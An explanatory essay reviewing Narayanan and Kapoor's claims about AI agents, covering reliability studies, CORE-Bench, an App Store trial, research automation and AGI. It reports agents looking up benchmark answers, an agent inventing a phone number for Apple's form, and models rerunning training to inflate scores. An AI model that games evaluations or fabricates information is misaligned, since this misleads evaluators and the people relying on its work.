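| 99% | 99% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. But it has to notice an error before it can repair it. That is easier when a program crashes and produces an error message than when the agent books a flight with the wrong credit card and receives an ordinary confirmation.

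The critics' next large study contains good evidence that agents repair their errors. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. On two science benchmarks, agents almost always failed at least once when trying to use a tool, even when they solved the task. If every error had made the run fail, they would have solved almost nothing. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. That figure may exaggerate the benefit of repair, since errors are probably easier to fix on easier tasks.

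The researchers also used a language model to search the agents' logs for behaviour that the scores did not show. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online. Others had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Most benchmarks give zero both to an agent that makes such a booking and to one that admits it cannot find a flight, although only the booking would cost a customer money.

The study's finding about reasoning needs more caution. According to the abstract, more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of cases, but the results section counts 21 of 36 comparisons in which accuracy was lower *or the same*. "High" reasoning for Anthropic's models also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, far less than later agents used. The finding was a fair warning to customers who paid for extra reasoning in 2025, but it was weak evidence about what much longer reasoning could achieve.

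### Did agents become more reliable?

In early 2026 the group tried to measure reliability separately from ability. In *New Paper*, the post announcing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the AI industry lacked even a good definition of reliability. They borrowed their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails predictably and does limited harm when it fails.

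*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied twelve such measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

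They found only small improvements in overall reliability over two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Most models handled tool failures well. But agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next, and rewording a task without changing its meaning could still make some of them fail.

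Part of this result may come from the formula. For each task, the researchers calculated consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent therefore scores 1 whether it succeeds every time or fails every time. If an old model never solved a task and a new model solves it in three runs out of five, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the new model. This measure is only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so it can't explain the whole pattern, but agents can make some progress that doesn't show up on the graph.

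Later results from CORE-Bench were also mixed. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models repeatedly and found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. The models succeeded 93 percent of the time on average, but their average stated confidence was 32 percent, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. Users could therefore rely on these agents to get most tasks right, but couldn't use their stated confidence to identify the ones they had got wrong.

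In *RFC AI Agent Security*, a Princeton University submission to government, the group put its findings more bluntly, writing that agents "cannot tell when they are likely to fail". The results from the CORE-Bench runs and GAIA fit that claim, but on the airline tasks newer models had become better at telling their successes from their failures.

An agent's unreliability matters less when a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person can review its output, but would be unacceptable for handling customer service unattended. They said this was why coding assistants had spread widely while still unreliable.

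### How CORE-Bench went from 20 to 95 percent

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 scientific papers. At the hardest level, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Scientists do this whenever they check or build on someone else's study, and it is often surprisingly difficult.

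| When | Result at the time |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Best score about 20% |
| December 2024 | Best score 38%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Autumn 2025 | Best score 51%, by Claude Opus 4.1 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scores 42% |
| December 3, 2025 | Opus 4.5 scores 78% in Claude Code, and 95% after corrected grading |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100% on a revised version |

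The jump in December 2025 came from a change of scaffold, the software around the model. The critics had tested Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried the same model in Claude Code, his company's scaffold for programming, and got a far better result. After the critics spent three days checking it, Kapoor confirmed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score had risen from 42 to 78 percent.

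Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. The critics had run each task three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected an answer that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team judged the agent's answers to eight such tasks correct and dropped a ninth because its data had disappeared from the web. These changes brought the score to 95 percent. Of the 53 points gained, 36 came from the scaffold and 17 from the grading changes.

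A week after the critics reported that Opus 4.5 could do less than half of these tasks, they learned that it could do nearly all of them. They had warned for years that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but their own benchmark had greatly understated it. They published the correction prominently and rightly concluded that some grading errors become visible only when an agent is good enough to run into them.

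The Claude Code scaffold did not help every model. On the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent with CORE-Agent and 42 percent with Claude Code. Kapoor suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with its own software, or that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models were now hindering stronger ones.

The critics then checked whether the high scores were real, and neither shortcuts nor familiar subjects could explain the results. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, for example because the answer was already in one of the files. They fixed or removed these tasks and added new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the revised version, and the next four each scored 97 percent. They also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering,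 and two agents solved all of them.

CORE-Bench is still easier than real scientific work. Its tasks include only code that runs in under about 45 minutes, and they require reproducing a few results instead of a whole paper. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 20 real papers. Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce results from ten papers, five with an agent's help and five without. Working without the agent took about 2.1 times as long. Five of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit, and none of the aided attempts did. In 19 of the 25 aided attempts, the agent did all the work once the person had started it.

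The logs from this experiment are also relevant to the hundred-step calculation. Agents ran into 114 obstacles, such as missing software, and fully or partly overcame all but two. People working alone left 11 of their 60 unresolved. The experiment was small, its participants co-wrote the paper, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct. Still, it suggests that agents overcome obstacles in this kind of work at least as well as trained people do.

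### Testing an agent on one long job

The critics argued that benchmarks were no longer enough once agents could work for days. One experiment, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can execute), cost about $20,000, so a benchmark with 100 tasks of that size would cost $2 million per model. Benchmark tasks also have to be precise enough for software to grade, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks. And an agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a website's test for robots, and nobody can clear those tests by hand across hundreds of tasks.

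In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommended using open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks. In these tests, an agent attempts one long real-world job, people may help it past incidental obstacles, and researchers study the run in detail. Companies had already published many such experiments, but usually without enough information for outsiders to interpret them. The paper therefore proposed that evaluators should state what ability they are testing, record every human intervention, study and publish the logs, monitor the agent while it works, rehearse the evaluation, and report its cost.

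For their first trial, the researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, which included certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots, compliance forms and Apple's review. They spent about eight hours setting up accounts and equipment and rehearsed twice. The agent then built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple approved it ten days later. Checking for Apple's reply cost about $975 more, although the agent cut the hourly cost from $35 to $3 without being asked.

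People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or technical faults. The fifth was the agent's own failure, because it had forgotten where to find a set of login details. The researchers admitted that the count depended on judgement. For example, they blamed a crash on the scaffold rather than the agent.

The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, which was worse than a lapse of memory. It could have asked for one, as it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.

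This was a single run, so it shows that an agent can publish an app but not how often one would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. The researchers still thought the result serious enough to warn Apple four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in bulk. They treated the demonstration as a sign of what was coming, which is the opposite of what people expect from critics of AI hype.

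### Google's $916 operating system

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. A few days later, the critics published a response, and it is a good example of how they read a company's demonstration. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found that Google had left out most of what a reader would need to judge the achievement:

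- The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released it or explained how many attempts it took to write.
- Google wrote that people gave no guidance or corrections during the final run, but did not specify whether anyone had restarted or approved anything, or how many runs had failed. In an earlier run, the agents had apparently cheated.
- Students often write small operating systems as coursework, so plenty of examples are online. Google mentioned this problem but did not report any check for copying.
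- Google had not released the operating system's code or the agents' logs.

The critics argued that outsiders had no way to find out whether the operating system worked or whether the agents had copied it. Their evidence doesn't show that it failed or was copied. The length of the prompt seems the most damaging point, because whoever wrote those thousands of lines may have done much of the design work in them. The $916 covers what the agents used, but not the time spent writing the prompt and building the scaffold.

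The critics also gave Google credit for publishing the exact cost, which many companies don't do. They accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck, and they warned readers not to dismiss all such demonstrations as "puffery".

### Larger programs written by agents

Two other projects were better examples than Google's. Anthropic's C compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, and the coding company Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a web browser with a million lines of code. In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues called both projects strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on well-specified tasks. They considered the projects weaker evidence that the results are good enough for real use, because users had reported technical faults in both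 programs.

In 2026 engineers also used agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. People already relied on both programs, so the engineers had a strong reason to make sure the new versions worked, unlike Google with an operating system that nobody needed.

Rewriting an existing program also suits an agent unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. So the rewrites are better evidence of how agents perform on tasks where automatic tests can catch errors than on tasks without such tests.

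Agents still do badly in some tests of everyday software engineering. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* reports a benchmark that tracks how code deteriorates as agents keep working on it. GPT-6 Astra completed 16 percent of the stages under the strictest scoring and 69 percent under the most lenient. In Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, the best models completed 35 percent of tasks to the standard of a senior engineer. Snorkel AI promotes these benchmarks as ones that current models fail, so they are not a fair sample of programming work. But the results do suggest that it is easier for agents to write code that passes its tests than code that people will want to maintain.

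### Demonstrations, reliability and pace

| Call | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| High scores for elaborate agents often reflected retries, cost or shortcuts instead of better design (July 2024). | Held |
| Google's account did not support the claim that agents could now build complex software cheaply (May 2026). | Held |
| Agents may be able to do a task but not reliably enough to take people out of the loop (December 2024). | Held |
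| Two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability (2026). | Partly held |
| Fixing two problems with reasoning models might let agents build complex, working apps from a prompt (December 2024). | Held |
| It might take a decade or more to build products that make full use of the AI of 2024 (December 2024). | Open |

The verdict on Google's operating system is about the evidence Google offered, not about whether agents can write complex software. The rewrites of Bun and of Copilot's agent suggest that they can, at least when they have an existing program to copy.

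The December 2024 claim about reliability was modest, and even the success with the iPhone app is consistent with it, since the agent invented a phone number and someone had to discover this afterwards. The stronger claim, that reliability had barely improved, is true of GAIA but less so of the airline tasks. It also fits poorly with CORE-Bench, where agents went from failing most tasks to completing nearly all of them consistently across repeated runs.

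The remark about apps takes up one sentence in a long essay about whether AI progress was slowing down. Narayanan and colleagues added that existing tools for building apps from a prompt did not work well. They were right about the tools, and also that the obstacles were fixable, though they did not say when they would be fixed. By July 2026, Narayanan had told an audience of AI researchers, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI's abilities in software engineering were advancing very rapidly and that their own profession would have to adapt first.

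## What did they say about AGI and self-improving AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly avoided predicting when AGI will arrive. They argue that its arrival would matter less than people expect, because no single lab achievement would suddenly transform the economy or the balance of power between countries. They allow one possible exception, AI that does the research to build better AI, and in 2026 they tested how close agents are to doing that research. The agents handled the engineering well but the research badly. The tests covered only two research questions, and companies have since released stronger models, so it is too early to judge most of the critics' predictions about AGI and self-improving AI.

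### A ladder with an unknown number of rungs

In their 2024 book, Narayanan and Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder on which each higher rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Engineers built the earliest machines for a single job. A programmable computer could do many jobs, but a programmer had to write instructions for each one. Machine learning replaced many of those instructions with examples, and a model already trained on large amounts of text needs few examples or none. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, the highest rung when the book came out, often need only a request in plain English.

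Nobody on one rung of the ladder can see how many are left, and researchers have often thought they were near the top. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The ladder is a good warning against assuming that today's methods lead all the way to AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off, since there may be only one rung left.

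### Why they say AGI is not a milestone

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, several well-known commentators called it a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the next month with *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in AI Snake Oil. They wrote that it "isn't crazy" to think o3 is AGI, but that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

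Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could tell whether they had succeeded by whether the bomb exploded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither a clear test of success nor such an immediate political effect.

They argue that people will not agree that AGI has arrived, because every kind of definition has a flaw. OpenAI once defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether that happens depends on laws and employers as well as on the model. For example, medical researchers are allowed to run experiments on patients, but society shouldn't let an AI system do that on its own, however capable it is. Other definitions depend on whether a system really reasons or understands, which is hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores are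 easy to apply but have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks.

The critics then imagined a much better o3 that could find anything on the web and run any program it found. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess program. They thought such a system would meet some definitions of AGI but would still "probably fail badly at many real-world tasks". This was a good forecast. By late 2026 AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, but even the best model still failed most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

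They also expected no sudden economic effects, because businesses take a long time to build products around a new technology and reorganise their work. They did not expect any country to gain a lasting lead, because hundreds of thousands of people understand the technology and companies cannot keep its secrets for long. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese models had since narrowed the gap, partly by training on the outputs of American models. This method helps companies keep up with the leaders, but it is less clear that it can help them overtake.

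The essay's argument about danger depends on the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what people let it do. A model may be able to design a chemical experiment, but somebody has to give it permission to order the materials. The distinction is sound, but people are tempted to give power to capable systems. When the critics later tested how well agents could do research, they gave the agents a computer, an email account and money to rent more machines, because the agents could achieve little without these.

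### When AGI arrives, and whether it matters

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's economic effects to take decades, even if a company built AGI tomorrow. Many readers misread this as a claim that AGI itself is decades away. A breakthrough next year would refute them only if a sudden economic transformation followed soon afterwards.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan came closest to saying that AGI was far off. He complained that people use the same few words for several different goals, and that this gets more confusing as AI gets closer to those goals. He compared them to explorers sailing toward Hawaii who call all the islands by one name. He agreed that AGI is already here in one economic sense, because today's models could transform the economy once people have dealt with problems such as reliability and regulation. But he thought there was "still a very long way to go"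 before AI becomes humanlike.

His main example was creativity. People who sleep on a problem sometimes return with a better way of thinking about it, and he said current models cannot improve their own understanding in this way. He also said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the famous flashes of insight that connect unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas and called his explanations hypotheses. Anyone who relied on "nowhere close" would have been badly surprised by the Riemann proof four months later, although the proof does not make Claude humanlike.

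### AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which can then do the next round of research faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, notes that scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades and that leading companies now increasingly use AI in their research.

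Simple arithmetic shows why people worry about self-improving AI. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and however many there are, they total less than 24 months. On paper, progress becomes unlimited within two years. But suppose three of the original 12 months are training runs that no AI agent can shorten, and only the other nine months of work halve each time. The first three generations then take 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months, so after two years the company is still finishing its third, and no later generation can take less than three months.

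Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world to look more like the second example, but they take the first seriously. In the 2025 essay they wrote "We could be wrong about this" and called for early warning systems. Their approach depends on comparing AI with past technologies such as electricity, and the comparison is weakest for AI that does AI research, because electricity had no similar ability to improve itself. Narayanan said in his keynote that the approach holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, giving recursive self-improvement as an example.

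He also warned that companies might claim recursive self-improvement for very different achievements. A company might have a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor, test them automatically and keep the ones that help, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. He thought near-term self-improvement could make models much faster and more efficient, since both are easy to measure, but he did not expect it to make them creative.

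OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Why a hundredfold speedup may not help much

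In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post in AI as Normal Technology, the critics explain their doubts with Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl used it to show how little a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a research project that lasts 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The remaining 10 days do not change, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. If AI can speed up only 50 of the days, the project still takes 50.5 days and is about twice as fast.

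| Share of the work AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share is 100 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 9 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |

The share of the work that AI automates matters far more than how fast AI does it, and nobody knows that share for AI research. Epoch AI has started to estimate it by dividing the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings don't show how much time each task takes or which tasks hold up the others.

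The law also assumes that the slow part stays the same size. Researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI cannot make the chips faster just by thinking. But an agent that chooses experiments better needs fewer of them, so AI can shrink this bottleneck. It is therefore important to know whether agents have the judgement to choose experiments well.

### Agents on unpublished research

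Benchmarks mostly test research tasks that software can score. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences instead, but acceptance depends heavily on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

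*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in August 2026, introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is written but not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. That paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect new data that such a model can't handle. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credit for renting processors. The human authors had helped choose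 budgets large enough for the questions.

They rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1, the lowest possible mark. David Africa, who graded the first, called the experimental choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure:

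- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.
- They were uncreative when an idea failed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.
- They did not backtrack properly. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first day and never started afresh.
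- They managed time and money badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines, and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

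### How much can two papers show?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two cases is a small sample, and that the graders, who were also co-authors of the study, knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, is known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and the researchers warn that these doubts could have affected how they designed the experiment and read the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views and released most of the material so that others can check it.

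The study also lacked a human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody asked other skilled researchers to try them in six days. The agents fell well short of a publishable paper, but a person might have too in the same time.

A reader of the critics' post raised a different objection, that a better scaffold might have improved the results. An agent's ability to budget time, remember goals and decide when work is good enough depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators also thought the scaffold might explain a failure. The critics had good reason to take this seriously, since changing the scaffold had almost doubled one model's score on their own CORE-Bench. The OpenClaw bug also forced one agent to restart 14 times, and it lost some context each time.

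Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The result weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because it came from a single run and the researchers had put less effort into refining the Codex set-up. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research.

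### Other tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI, which has no comparable reputation for doubting rapid progress, got a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a new way of training language models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the models' methods with a human one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, or 35 percent ignoring how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's limits.

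Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5's notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had found no such cheating in the shadow evaluations. One likely reason is that those evaluations, unlike InnovationEval, did not give the agents a number to raise. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye still describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

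*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points the other way. It tested models and human experts on eight AI research problems, each with a clear score to improve. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient by this measure, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

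This is probably the best evidence against the critics, because it suggests that AI can ease the bottleneck of slow experiments. But the quality of the models' final results did not accelerate in the same way, and doubled only about every 15 months. The two trends are compatible because scores on such problems usually rise quickly and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score many hours sooner.

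Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas that did not exist in the literature, and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this result does little to support the critics. Efficiency fell by about half on four problems where the researchers hid the scoring method. That result is more telling, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

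OpenAI's November 2026 figures cover everyday work. Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Staff had delegated these tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and people probably delegate what they think an agent can do. The figure seems low given that September's "research intern" could supposedly do some tasks lasting days, but both can be true if agents sometimes succeed at long tasks and often fail at shorter ones. According to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so they evidently find them useful despite the failures.

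| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TasteVal | Choose experiments that raise a given score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| OpenAI's report | Finish delegated tasks that take people two to four hours | 46% completed |
| InnovationEval | Invent a method that raises a given score | 15% of the human method's improvement |
| Shadow evaluations | Decide what would answer a question, then answer it | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

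These results can all be true because the tests leave different amounts of the research to the AI. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success, but in the shadow evaluations the agent had to decide what would count as a good answer, and it failed at this. The age of the models also matters. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, was slightly less efficient than the experts on TasteVal, so Opus 5.5 might write better papers.

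Three other studies suggest that AI models are particularly weak at choosing what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time, and another researcher an estimated 77 percent. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found that models' proposals matched the broad directions scientists later took but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

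### What forecasters expected in 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

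The critics' 2025 essay had recommended researcher Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades. Erdil remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

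For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens by the end of the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and some members may since have moved to earlier dates, as Patel did.

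These dates are for different events. Automating every occupation is a much harder test than automating AI research alone, because a single occupation that resists automation can delay it by years. Forecasts also depend heavily on which trend people extend. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's three-month doubling into a published model of AI progress, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

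### Which results would settle the question?

| Call | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| People will not agree on when AGI has arrived (May 2025). | Held |
| A much better o3 would meet some definitions of AGI but fail at many real-world tasks (May 2025). | Held |
| AGI will not have sudden economic or strategic effects (May 2025). | Open |
| Language models seem nowhere close to great feats of human creativity (July 2026). | Partly held, and only because of the hedges |
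| Humanlike AI is still a very long way off (July 2026). | Open |
| Agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research (August 2026). | Held |
| Self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon (August 2026). | Open |

InnovationEval independently supports the claim about open-ended research, but the claim is about the models of mid-2026 and could go out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, and they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. A convincing version would mix the agents' papers with human ones so that the graders could not tell them apart. If agents did about as well as people on a few dozen questions, the main bottleneck the critics have identified would no longer apply.

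That still wouldn't prove that runaway self-improvement had begun, because other bottlenecks might remain. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code it produces or the number of experiments it runs. The clearest sign would be equally large improvements in AI arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, without a matching increase in computing power or staff. If agents took over most research tasks and the intervals stayed about the same, the critics' argument from Amdahl's law would look right.

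The claim about AGI's effects is harder to test because the critics reject every definition that could be used to date AGI's arrival. Forecasters could still test it by agreeing in advance on a demanding standard, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, and watching what happens after a model meets it. If economic output or unemployment jumped within a year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about AGI's effects, whatever they had predicted about its timing.

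## Can AI beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best people, and they changed opinions in text conversations more effectively than champion debaters. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still holds, but narrowly. The persuasion prediction has failed if it covers persuasion in general, but researchers have done little to test whether AI is better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests.

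### What they predicted, and why

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with "simple automated tools", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They set no deadline and gave no probability. They admitted that the predictions were imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience when trying to persuade someone.

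They reasoned that AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess, only in the few tasks where human limitations are severe enough. They thought that most of the remaining error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible because the world is noisy, and that trained people are already close to the limit. For forecasting, this is the same argument they made against predictive AI. An election may be decided by a scandal that has not happened yet, so no model can have data on it.

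The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80 percent:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Suppose a candidate really has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who knows this and says 70 percent will average 0.21 over many such elections, and nobody can do better. Someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

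*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is noise, and only the second depends on skill. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the score, so a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better than a good one.

The argument's weak point is that *p* depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a coin toss to someone who has seen no polls may look nearly certain to someone who has seen them all. By reading far more than any person can, an AI system could therefore reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people. The argument shows that there is a limit to forecasting accuracy, but not that people have reached it. It is weaker still for persuasion, because nobody had measured how persuasive the best possible persuader would be.

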